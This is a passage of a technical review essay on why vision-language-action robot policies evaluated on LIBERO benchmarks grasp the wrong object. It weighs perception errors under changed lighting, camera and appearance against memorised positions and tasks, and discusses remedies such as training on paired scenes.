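| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 1.1 |

Average success across all ten policies fell by 62 percentage points when the camera moved and by 60 when the arm's starting pose changed. The drop was 40 points for noise, 30 each for lighting and layout, 25 for rewritten instructions and 23 for backgrounds. But some of the camera moves doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene, which a person would notice at once even if the task stayed easy.

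The policies behind these averages also differ enormously. New backgrounds lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by less than five points, while new light left OpenVLA with almost no successes. Fei and colleagues started from OpenVLA to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT that has no wrist camera, so both policies have the same pair of vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and both see the scene through one external camera. Under new light, this version succeeds in 68.2% of runs and OpenVLA in 4.4%. The two differ in how they output movements and in their later training, which also adjusts the encoders. So the cues an encoder relies on most before robot training can't by themselves determine how well the robot handles new light.

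Fei and colleagues later dropped the easiest tasks and published the remaining 10,030 as a benchmark. One recent policy, from *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), has nearly the opposite profile to OpenVLA-OFT on this benchmark. It runs its language model less often than its action head and gives the action head fresh images through a small second encoder. Yang, Shen and colleagues trained that encoder on robot videos to fill in hidden patches and predict motion and depth, partly because depth stays the same when lighting and texture change.

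Leap-VLA did better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moved (77.2% against 56.4%), but far worse with new lighting (53.5% against 88.7%) and new backgrounds (55.6% against 93.3%). Yang and colleagues suggest that their policy locates objects by geometry and motion but has overfitted to the light and colour of its training scenes. They did not test this explanation by swapping the encoder, and the two policies differ in almost every other part. Still, the result shows that training an encoder on depth does not guarantee that a policy will work well when surfaces look different.

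Two changes together can also do more harm than their separate effects predict. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes. It succeeded in 86% of runs with a new background, 82% with new light and 67% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 70% of runs with both, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The gap was larger when the camera moved. The model succeeded in 57% of runs with only the camera moved and 38% with a new background as well, compared with the 49% or so that independence predicts. A new background that does little harm from the usual viewpoint can evidently do more from an unusual one.

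Much of the sensitivity to the camera probably comes from training on demonstrations that all share one viewpoint. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with varied scenes, its success rate after camera moves rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the extra camera angles were only 5° away from those in the test, so the policy had already seen nearly the same views. The extra demonstrations did not vary the starting pose, and success from a new one rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

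### What the wrist camera contributes

Many robot arms carry a second camera on the wrist, near the gripper. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT lost 18 points under new lighting and 43 when the external camera was moved, but nothing with new backgrounds. The 43-point loss is easy to understand, because Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, which left the wrist view unchanged.

To test how well policies work with only the wrist camera, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs when only the external camera was black. They conclude that the wrist camera supplies close-range information about geometry and contact that changes little with the lighting.

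This probably explains part of the resistance to new light, but a wrist camera is most useful once the gripper is near the object. When the external view is black, the arm still has to reach roughly the right part of the table, and a policy that has memorised the route could do that without recognising anything. The successes in the dark may therefore be due partly to memory and partly to good close-range vision.

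### Added objects, moved targets and replaced goals

The layout figures in the table combine two kinds of change, which Fei and colleagues also tested separately. In one, they added unfamiliar objects from a set of 416, a nuisance change because the original reach still works. In the other, they moved or turned the target, which requires a different reach.

Adding objects to the scene only slightly lowered the success of π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA (a relative of OpenVLA-OFT), but moving the target lowered it a great deal. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on remembered positions, although they first read the small effect of added objects as a sign that the policies attend to the right object. A robot that always reaches for the same spot would also ignore a new object elsewhere on the table, but it would miss a target that had moved.

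Two further tests changed only the words. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks, as in the test by Fang, Feng and colleagues. Fei and colleagues report a marked drop only on the long tasks.

In the other test, Fei and colleagues left the object scenes unchanged but asked for a different item already on the table, such as the butter instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In all five runs they illustrate, the robot competently picked up the original item and put it in the basket. The robot clearly pursued the wrong object, but changed appearance can't have been the cause because the camera images looked just as they had in training.

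### Reaches that miss the right object

For light, noise and camera position, the best clues in *LIBERO-Plus* are a few dozen captioned pictures of failed runs. After a camera move, the robot located the target inaccurately. New shadows shifted its estimate of the target's position, and blur had a similar effect. The captions describe the robot choosing the wrong object in only two situations. With extra objects present, it mistook a nearby object for the plate, and when the instruction called the target a "dark-colored dish", it went to the cookies. Fei and colleagues chose these examples and did not count them, but the examples suggest that changes to the image itself more often make the robot misjudge where the target is than pursue a different object.

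Kwon and colleagues provide firmer evidence of the same pattern on a real arm, though they changed the geometry by moving the robot's base. They had π0.5 pick up and place objects. It succeeded in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and in 2 of 30 with a new one. Every failure was a missed grasp. A person then watched a failed run and wrote a one-sentence correction, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software turned into a fixed push added to the arm's movements. Success rose to 30 of 30 in both conditions with the familiar object and to 24 of 30 with the new one.

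The push only made the reach slightly lower or longer, so it would not have helped if the arm had been heading for a different object. Its success is therefore good evidence that the robot had the right target but misjudged the distance.

Kwon and colleagues found wrong-object errors in simulation, in 25% and 22% of failing instructions. These errors are weak evidence about the effect of changed appearance, because the instructions were new to the policies but the scenes were largely familiar.

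These figures also leave out many cases in which a robot took the wrong object. Kwon and colleagues assigned a single cause to each of the 133 failing combinations of policy and instruction, so they counted a robot that took the wrong bowl after misreading "the middle bowl" under misunderstanding instead. The share of instructions that led to a wrong object must therefore be well above a quarter.

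### Recording the approach

*From Intention to Execution* is one of the few studies that measure which object the robot approaches. Fang and colleagues built a suite of 50 simulated tasks called INT-ACT, in which the robot usually has to put one object on another. They count the robot's intention as correct in an episode if the gripper ever comes close to the object it is supposed to move. In two case studies, they also recorded a wrong-object attempt whenever the robot moved any other object.

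A single episode can count as both a correct intention and a wrong-object attempt, for example when a robot pushes an orange aside and then reaches for the juice box. Neither measure records which object the robot went to first.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with a correct intention. Magma and SpatialVLA are VLAs from other groups. The second π0 row is for a version that started from the pretrained vision-language model and learned movements only from this robot's data.

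| Policy | Original tasks | Unfamiliar object to pick up | Distractors added | Indirect wording | Distractors and indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 89.5 | 38.9 |
| π0, this robot's data only | 100 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 55.0 |
| Magma | 96.5 | 96.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 55.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 | 100 | 61.8 | 90.5 | 50.8 |

Robots approach unfamiliar objects almost as reliably as familiar ones. A coke can, which never appears in the robot data used for fine-tuning, was generally easier to grasp than the familiar carrot. Robots also usually approach the right object when the instruction describes its looks, such as "a purple object" for an aubergine. Fine-tuned π0 came close to the right object in 95.5% of those episodes, but grasped it much less often than when the instruction named it.

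Distractors and indirect wording together hurt fine-tuned π0 much more than either does alone. If their effects were independent, it would approach the right object in about 74% of episodes, but it did so in only 39%. The same calculation for SpatialVLA gives 56%, close to the actual 51%, so distractors alone account for most of its difficulty. These estimates are rough because the categories contain partly different tasks.

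Fang and colleagues report two case studies of how often robots went for the wrong object. In the "put carrot on plate" task, such attempts stayed near zero with an added distractor or a reworded instruction. They rose sharply, especially for fine-tuned π0, when the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable and a toy bunny stood nearby. In the other task, the robot had to move a box of orange juice while an orange was also on the table, and every policy often moved the wrong object.

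Poor vision probably doesn't explain these errors. The bunny and the orange are the objects that best match a word in the instruction, so the policies seem to have recognised them well enough to pursue them. Fang and colleagues also asked PaliGemma, the model underlying π0, simple questions about these scenes. Before any robot training, it showed considerable understanding of what the instructions referred to. The trained policy apparently matches single words to objects without using the relation between the words.

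A new appearance elsewhere in the scene was enough to lead one policy, SpatialVLA, away from the object it had to reach first. When Fang and colleagues changed only the object that the robot should put things on, how often it approached the correct object fell from 100% to 42.5%, even though the object to pick up was the same kind as before. When the object to pick up was also unfamiliar, the rate fell to 17.7%.

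INT-ACT does not test new lighting, backgrounds or camera positions. Its simulator pastes objects into photographs of real scenes, which makes such changes difficult, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that recent policies are fairly robust to changes in lighting and background. Its reassuring results on new objects therefore don't show how policies handle familiar objects under new lighting.

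### Wrong grasps in clutter

Distractors were a modest problem in INT-ACT, but its scenes were sparse. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator to create 6,000 cluttered scenes, each with one to twelve household objects around the target. The added objects did not make the instruction ambiguous, and they left a gap around the target and at least half of it visible to the camera.

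Success rates fell sharply for the three policies that ran on all the scenes. π0 dropped from 71% to 47%, CogACT from 74% to 48%, and SpatialVLA from 59% to 24%. The decline levelled off after about five distractors. Partly covering the target also lowered success, and most of that drop occurred by the time a fifth of the target was hidden.

Clutter can cause failure by physically getting in a robot's way, even when it doesn't confuse the robot. Robots running π0 touched a distractor in 84% of runs, and those running CogACT did so in 87%. But contact often didn't prevent success. π0 completed its task in 38% of runs despite touching a distractor, and in only 9% without touching one.

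Rasouli and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the gripper failed to reach the target, failed to grasp it, or failed later. Among the failures to reach the target, grasping a distractor was common. In one scene the robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and in another it took a tin of Spam instead of a can of 7UP.

These two mistakes don't fit the simple account that robots follow surface and people follow shape. A screwdriver and a spoon have different surfaces but similar long, thin outlines, so a robot that relied on shape might well confuse them. The spam tin is blue and box-shaped, while the 7UP can is green and cylindrical, so neither colour nor shape explains that error. The scenes are selected examples, and Rasouli and colleagues did not test which feature led the robot to the wrong object.

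For each failed reach, they also measured how close the gripper came to the target. CogACT mostly came close, while π0 was sometimes more than half a metre away. They infer that π0 is more likely to mistake one object for another. That may be right, but an arm that hesitates or wanders would also stay far from the target.

Between them, the three policies solved about 67% of the scenes, while the best one alone solved 48%. One policy therefore often failed in a scene that another could solve, which suggests that failures came more from differences in what the policies learned than from targets that no robot could have found.

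Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with π0, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations containing only the objects needed for the task. The robot sometimes went for the wrong object even when there was just one distractor, as one would expect, since such training never requires it to tell the target from an irrelevant object. When the team added demonstrations with distractors, success in clutter rose from 47% to 65%. Collisions also became rarer, so better recognition probably explains only part of the improvement.

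### Hiding the target from the camera

None of these experiments isolates the surface of the target. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, came closer by covering the target in the camera images in three ways while the robot worked. A mosaic turns it into coarse blocks, which destroys fine texture but keeps its rough colours and extent. A black mask removes colour and texture and leaves a dark patch where the object was. The most severe edit fills the area with the background colour, so the object nearly disappears.

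The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

| Policy | Unedited | Target as mosaic | Target blacked out | Target erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.6 | 57.5 | 40.8 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA | 69.5 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 21.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 36.0 |

The mosaic lowered success by 14 to 29 points, so fine surface texture matters at most moderately, even if its loss caused every additional failure. OpenVLA did almost as well with a black patch as with a mosaic, but its success fell another 31 points when the patch disappeared. It seems to depend mostly on something visible being there. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell 29 points between the mosaic and the black patch, which suggests that it depends more on colour or shading.

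The order of the edits affects these differences, and the numbers are not very stable. In another experiment in the same paper, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of unedited runs, ten percentage points more than in this one.

The black patch is a poor silhouette, so the results don't show that the policies can find objects by shape about half the time. The patch's edge comes from the mask and may not follow the object exactly. The patch also hides edges inside the outline, such as the rim of a bowl, which the robot may need to judge depth and close its gripper. The other objects keep their ordinary surfaces, so a policy that looks for familiar colours is more likely to choose a distractor, as with the red bowl in the earlier illustration.

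In LIBERO's spatial-relation tasks, the robot has to pick up a black bowl, so a black mask hardly changes the bowl's main colour. Yet with the mask, π0.5's success fell from 95.8% to 23.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 92.8% to 35.4%. If the mask covered only the bowl, the loss of colour can't explain these drops. The missing rim and shading are more likely causes, and they could just as easily make the robot fail to grasp the bowl as make it choose the wrong one.

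Shi and colleagues recorded success and not the object approached, so the results can't separate the two.

With the target masked out, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 57% of runs on the object tasks, with rates ranging from 0% on one task to 96% on another. X-VLA, another policy in the study, succeeded in 94.2% of runs, compared with 98.6% when it could see the target. Traces of the object may have remained visible around the edge of the mask, but a robot that reliably picks up an object it can hardly see has probably learned where that object usually stands.

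Shi and colleagues also applied the same edits to the robot and the background. Erasing the robot's arm and gripper from the images reduced OpenVLA's success to almost zero, a larger drop than erasing the target caused. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell by only 18 points. This is another reason to interpret success rates under visual change carefully, since an edit can stop a policy from tracking its own arm without affecting its choice of object.

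The three policies' success fell by 3 to 8 points when the background was turned into a mosaic, and by 25 to 30 points when it was blacked out. Evidently the policies depend little on the fine texture of walls and tables and more on their broad colours and layout. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA's success fell by 51 points when the background was given a new texture. Since OpenVLA barely reacted to the mosaic, the new colours or large patterns are a more likely cause of that drop than the loss of the old detail.

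### When the named object is absent

If a new lamp or surface makes the target unrecognisable, the robot is in much the same position as if the target were missing, and it should stop. Yang and colleagues tested how Leap-VLA responds to missing objects by giving it instructions from other LIBERO groups, each chosen to include at least one object that wasn't in the scene.

The version trained only on successful demonstrations kept acting on objects in the scene in essentially every run. In one illustrated run it grasped an unrelated plate, and in another it knocked over a bottle. Yang and colleagues described this behaviour from inspection but did not count how often the version grasped each kind of object. They attribute it to training data in which every instruction can be carried out.

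Adding 240 short training examples that paired impossible instructions with no movement made the robot move less, but it still moved noticeably in about 40% of video frames. Also training it on written explanations that described the scene and judged whether it matched the instruction brought this down to 0%, including for combinations it had not seen in training. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary runs used as a check.

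The same policy could learn to distinguish scenes with and without the named object once its training required it, so poor perception does not fully explain the original failure. However, the extra training may also have improved its perception. The experiment covers one policy family and one benchmark, and it measures movement in the video, which does not identify an object.

It does suggest how a purely visual error could lead a robot to pursue the wrong object. If the encoder no longer recognizes the mug, a policy that has never learned to wait may reach for something else, even if the encoder doesn't mistake the bowl for a mug.

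## When the robot repeats a familiar place or task

A robot can also choose the wrong object because it has memorised a place or task, even when its vision works well enough. On the LIBERO benchmark, memorisation seems to cause more wrong choices than misperception does, at least when objects move or the request changes.

### Grasping at an empty spot

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, altered a task in which the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm went to the same spot and the gripper closed on nothing. The arm's path hardly changed in either case.

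The grasp at an empty spot is the more telling result, because an encoder might mistake soup for salad dressing, but an empty spot contains no object to mistake. Both results are illustrated cases without trial counts. The researchers also measured success as they moved the target further from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. This agrees with the moved-target tests in *LIBERO-Plus*.

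*LIBERO-PRO* also reports that policies ignore new instructions, but a software fault undermines that finding. Chen and colleagues found that the released code took each instruction from a file name, so the policy received the original sentence even in tests with reworded instructions or new requests. The simulator scored the new requests on the new task, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed them. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault. If the demonstration with nonsense words ("fdsgfdsgsd") used the same code, the policy never received those words.

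Chen and colleagues corrected the code and ran the tests again. The table gives success rates in percent, from 500 runs each.

| Policy and task group | Ordinary | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, objects | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, goals | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
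| π0.5, long tasks | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, spatial relations | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T N1.7, objects | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, goals | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, long tasks | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

New requests remain hard after the correction. The tasks are feasible, since a scripted program given every object's true position completed 90 of 100 new requests in the object scenes. Changes of appearance also lower performance, especially on long tasks, where π0.5 fell by 25 points and GR00T N1.7 by 34. But in every row, both policies did worse after a swap or a new request than after a change of appearance.

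### What the robot does instead

The 381 labelled runs of π0.5 mentioned earlier show what π0.5 does when it fails. Chen and colleagues changed the verb, object or destination in the instruction for some runs and moved objects in others. The annotator compared each run with the original behaviour, the behaviour the change required, and the other tasks in the training data.

The robot followed familiar behaviour in 69% of the runs. It repeated the scene's original task in 52%, performed another task from training in 15%, and joined pieces of familiar tasks in a few runs. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and collapsed in the remaining 4%. In one example, the robot was told to put a plate on the cabinet but neatly put the bowl there instead.

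The 69% depends on which changes the tests included. For two of them, a 10 cm shift of the target and a reworded description of its location, the familiar behaviour could still be correct. Without these, the share rises to 87% of 291 runs. The labels seem fairly reliable, as a second annotator agreed in 91% of 117 runs on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 tests but collapsed more often, in 13%.

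Changing the instruction often did change the robot's behavior, though not always correctly. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once in the goal scenes, π0.5 performed a different task it had been trained on in 21 of 30 runs. If the words had no effect, it would mostly have stayed with the original task.

The tests with moved objects distinguish how the robot chooses a target from how it steers towards it. After a swap, π0.5 usually went for the object now in the target's old place (25 of 30 runs). When the target only shifted by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it (25 of 30). In nine further runs, the researchers put another object in the target's old place and then shifted that object by 10 cm. The arm followed it and picked it up all nine times, although the instruction named a different object that was in view.

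So the robot was using its cameras rather than replaying a fixed recording. The nine runs don't show whether it could tell the two objects apart, because a policy that confused them might behave the same way.

This visual correction has a limited range. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects by different distances, left their old places empty, and counted how often the gripper first closed on the target. For π0.5, the rate was 100% for moves under 20 cm, 55% for 20 to 30 cm and 24% beyond that. For π0, it was 42.5% for the shortest moves and zero for the rest. The two shorter distance groups had only four scenes each, with ten runs per scene.

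### Whether the scene or the wording triggers the habit

A policy could link a remembered place to the scene or to the instruction. Swapping objects under the same instruction can't show which, because both links lead to the same spot. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for another object in it. A policy that relies on the scene should return to the original target. One that relies on the wording should reach for the place where the requested object stood in the training scenes for that instruction, and one that finds the object should go to where it stands now.

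The policies OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA returned to the original target's place. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the requested object's old place, even though the object was visible elsewhere.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, reached a different conclusion about π0.5 from a similar test. When they asked for another visible, reachable object in LIBERO's object scenes, π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7 and two policies trained with video prediction went for the original target in more than 96%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. The researchers attribute the pursuit of the original target to the scene.

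Part of the disagreement may arise because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot approached, whereas Zhang and colleagues recorded which place. If the original target now stands where the requested object stood in training, a robot that goes there because of the wording will appear to be following the scene. Zhang and colleagues also used only five pairs of scene and request, so their result may not hold for every scene.

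The training data help explain why the trigger differs between policies and tasks. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), each of the ten scenes in LIBERO's object group has a single task, as do eight of the nine scenes for long tasks. A policy can identify those tasks from the picture alone. The ten goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

Policies follow the instruction in that shared scene. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, OpenVLA-OFT was given another task's instruction and completed that task in 97% of runs. In a test by Jang and colleagues, two versions of GR00T N1.7 did so in 92% and 96% of runs. But each instruction had appeared with that scene in training, so a policy could also get these scores by recalling the right movement.

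### Locating an object without reaching it

A robot that goes to an object's old place may still have located the object in its new one. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring the attention weights from the object's name to the image patches that contained the object. Attention weights determine how much each part of a network's input contributes to processing another part.

In the original PaliGemma, this attention followed a wine bottle to its new position. After robot training, it still did so in π0.5 but not in π0 or π0-FAST. Across nine moved objects, attention from the name to the object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and close to the average in the other two. The same wrong reach can have different causes, since π0 may no longer locate the named object, while π0.5 often does. π0.5 also varied between objects, and its attention from the words "BBQ sauce"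 was hardly stronger on the sauce than on other things.

Attention alone doesn't prove that the policy uses the information, so the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. One runs through the image tokens, which receive information from the instruction before the action head uses them. The other runs directly from the instruction to the action head. The researchers counted only reaches that a remembered place could not explain.

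| π0.5 with the target moved | Reaches to the moved target, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image evidently helps the arm find the target, while the direct route draws it back to the old place. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 runs. In π0, the arm never reached the moved object when either route was blocked.

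These results are strong evidence that π0.5's errors don't all come from its vision. They also show that memory doesn't explain every error, because the robot still missed the moved target in two thirds of runs without the direct route. It may be poor at steering towards an object it has located when the distance is longer.

Chen and colleagues intervened at a similar point. The action head of π0.5 takes as input numbers that the rest of the model computes from the images and the instruction. Throughout each run, the researchers replaced these with numbers computed from the opening image and instruction of another task. They tested 50 pairs of tasks with four runs each. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The same intervention in GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 runs. The robots completed neither the original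 task nor the other one in any redirected run.

This shows that the replaced numbers influence where the arm goes, but it is weaker evidence that they encode a memorised task. The numbers included a picture of another scene, and swapping the view would also mislead an agent that locates objects. To address this, the researchers used recordings from a real arm and replaced either the instruction or the image in those numbers. The new instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, and the new image did so in about a fifth.

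The other check used 45 runs in which π0.5 had performed the wrong trained task after a change in wording. The researchers held the image constant and compared the model's numbers for the altered instruction with those for the ten trained instructions. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the task the robot had performed. Comparing the words alone identified that task in 22 runs. The numbers evidently reflected the robot's mistaken choice before it moved.

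### Why the demonstrations permit memorisation

Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies. Write s for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movements.

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

In the first, r(ℓ) is the thing the instruction refers to, such as the soup, and g finds it in the current scene. In the second, k(ℓ) is the trained instruction that most resembles the new one:

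k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

Here f turns an instruction into numbers, and d measures how far apart two instructions are. The lookup policy makes the movement that was paired with the nearest instruction, wherever the soup is. If every demonstration of "pick up the soup" has the soup in nearly the same spot, both policies make the same movement on all the training data.

The imitation penalty can hardly tell them apart either. Under flow matching, the best possible prediction of A − N (demonstrated actions minus noise) is its average given the mixture of the two, the mixing proportion t, the scene and the instruction. If the instruction nearly determines A, the scene adds almost nothing to that prediction:

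E[A − N | mixture, t, s, ℓ] ≈ E[A − N | mixture, t, k(ℓ)]

A policy therefore gains little by learning to locate the soup. The same is true of a policy that looks up its action from the scene, as long as each scene has one task. Neither formula fully describes π0.5, which adjusts its reach by 10 cm when needed and sometimes finds a moved object.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, also fault LIBERO's training data for linking each scene to one or a few tasks with nearly identical movements. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is unlikely to help. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of LIBERO demonstrations used for training from 25% to 100%, success after swaps in the object scenes fell from 39.6% to 23.8%. They trained only one policy at each size, so the fall may be due to chance. But in every task group and at every size, success after swaps and new requests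 stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in ordinary scenes.

### Large datasets made of separate pieces

Larger and more varied collections can have the same weakness. Open X-Embodiment, widely used to pretrain robot policies, contains over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues analysed 27 of its component datasets in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). Each dataset had little visual variety compared with common image datasets, and they hardly overlapped with one another. A camera angle or background can therefore reveal which laboratory made a recording, and so which tasks it is likely to show.

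They express this as a formula. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the target's position, and v something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. The strength of the link between them is

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where H measures variety in bits and I(u, v) is the information that one gives about the other. A value of 0 means that they are independent, and 1 means that each determines the other. Suppose two datasets of equal size have no positions or viewpoints in common, and position and viewpoint are independent within each dataset. Then

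Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of positions and viewpoints in the two datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Variety within each dataset weakens the shortcut, even if the two still have nothing in common.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks for a real robot arm, each with its own target object and camera viewpoint. When they then asked for one task from the other's viewpoint, the robot often did the task that belonged to the viewpoint. Human judges rated its reliance on this shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it succeeded in 20% of runs. After the researchers added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, the rating fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. The new demonstrations did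 not include the tested combinations of task and viewpoint. They seem to have helped by making the viewpoint an unreliable guide to the task.

More variety can also hurt performance. In a simulated version, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced a small VLA's success in new combinations to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint. These experiments show how the problem can arise, but Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

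### Training on paired scenes

The lookup policy would stop fitting the data if the same instruction sometimes required a different movement. Chen and colleagues generated such examples by mirroring or shifting a LIBERO scene and moving the arm along the correspondingly changed path. They kept only the runs in which the robot completed the task. Their full method also puts each demonstration and its counterpart in the same training step and adds their ordinary imitation penalties:

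L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms, so the policy has to use the scene to tell which movement applies.

With the language model frozen, π0.5's success after swaps rose from 36% to 59%, averaged over the four task groups. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. Putting counterparts in the same step added 2 to 5 points in three groups and nothing in the object group. When the researchers trained the entire model, its success was only 1.6 points higher than the official π0.5's in the goal scenes, but 17 to 26 points higher in the other groups.

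Familiar but mostly wrong behaviour fell from 69% of the 381 altered runs with the official model to 47% with the new demonstrations, while correct or nearly correct behaviour rose from 27% to 48%. The official model also had a different training recipe, so the new demonstrations may not account for all of the change.

In an early version, the researchers mirrored the object scenes from front to back, and success in ordinary scenes dropped from 94% to 24%. They explain that the main objects stayed in similar parts of the picture, so the policy could not tell which of two movements to make. Mirroring from left to right left success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back version raised it to 97%. Vision may have been the limit in the front-to-back case, since a person could probably tell the layouts apart by which item stood where. Success after swaps was still at most 12% in every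 early version, including the one with the shift, and rose only in the main models, which trained on all four groups together.

A policy trained on paired scenes learns only the distinctions those scenes contain. In the scenes about spatial relations, when the instruction named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, while the retrained policy did so in only 3. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that group mentions the same bowl, so the policy could complete the training tasks without using the object's name.

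The researchers trained policies for a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations in total for each policy. Some policies trained on one arrangement of four objects and a box, and others on four mirrored arrangements.

| Training | Usual places | New appearance | New places | Two cans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arrangement | 40/40 | 9/10 | 3/40 | 4/20 |
| Four arrangements | 37/40 | 9/10 | 30/40 | 12/14 |
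| Four arrangements, paired | 37/40 | 10/10 | 35/40 | 20/20 |

For the swapped cans, the last two rows come from separate models that had not trained on an arrangement matching the test. The first row is especially relevant to the effect of appearance. Replacing the usual coffee can with a white one, or the cardboard box with a white one, caused one failure in ten trials, while new places caused 37 in 40. The appearance test is small, and the robot may have passed it partly by going to the usual spot.

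Pairing can also work without new demonstrations. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, already contains demonstrations of the same instructions in scenes with differently placed drawers and switches. Pairing these raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each method was trained once.

### Acting without an instruction

A policy's default behaviour is easier to see when it has no instruction. Jang and colleagues ran each policy 200 times with an empty instruction in the scene that LIBERO's ten goal tasks share, and checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the tasks.

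| Policy | Completed some task (%) | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 63.0 | Wine bottle on the rack, or stove on |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5 | Bowl on the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5 | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | Touched the stove without completing a task |

An ordinary success rate would not show this behaviour. Each run started from the layout of one task, and π0.5 completed that task in only 9% of runs.

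All six policies started from the same 200 layouts, but their most common tasks differed, so the default task must depend on the policy and its training as well as the scene. The outcome from one starting layout often changed with the random noise in the action head, so the default isn't completely fixed. The most common task was the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx".

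When given an impossible request ("eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red"), the two versions of GR00T N1.7 also completed some other task, in 61% and 73% of runs. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept an arm still. After training to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless, GR00T N1.7 stopped completing tasks in those cases, but it still completed a task in 66–70% of runs when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

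### Whether repetition counts as pursuing a goal

These failures could plausibly be called goal misgeneralization. The robot remains capable, since it moves smoothly, corrects for small shifts and often finishes a task. But it consistently pursues a target nobody asked for, such as whatever stands in the soup's old place. The coin agent's learned goal of running right was no more sophisticated.

The main objection is that retrieving a movement differs from pursuing a goal. A robot whose goal is to get whatever stands in the old place should find another way there when something blocks its path, and it has no reason to close its gripper when the place is empty, as Zhou and colleagues' robot did. Policies in *LIBERO-Plus* also failed much more often when the arm merely started in a different pose, as one would expect from a memorised movement. The *LIBERO-Plus* result is weak evidence, because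 an unfamiliar pose could also cause a clumsy reach towards the right place.

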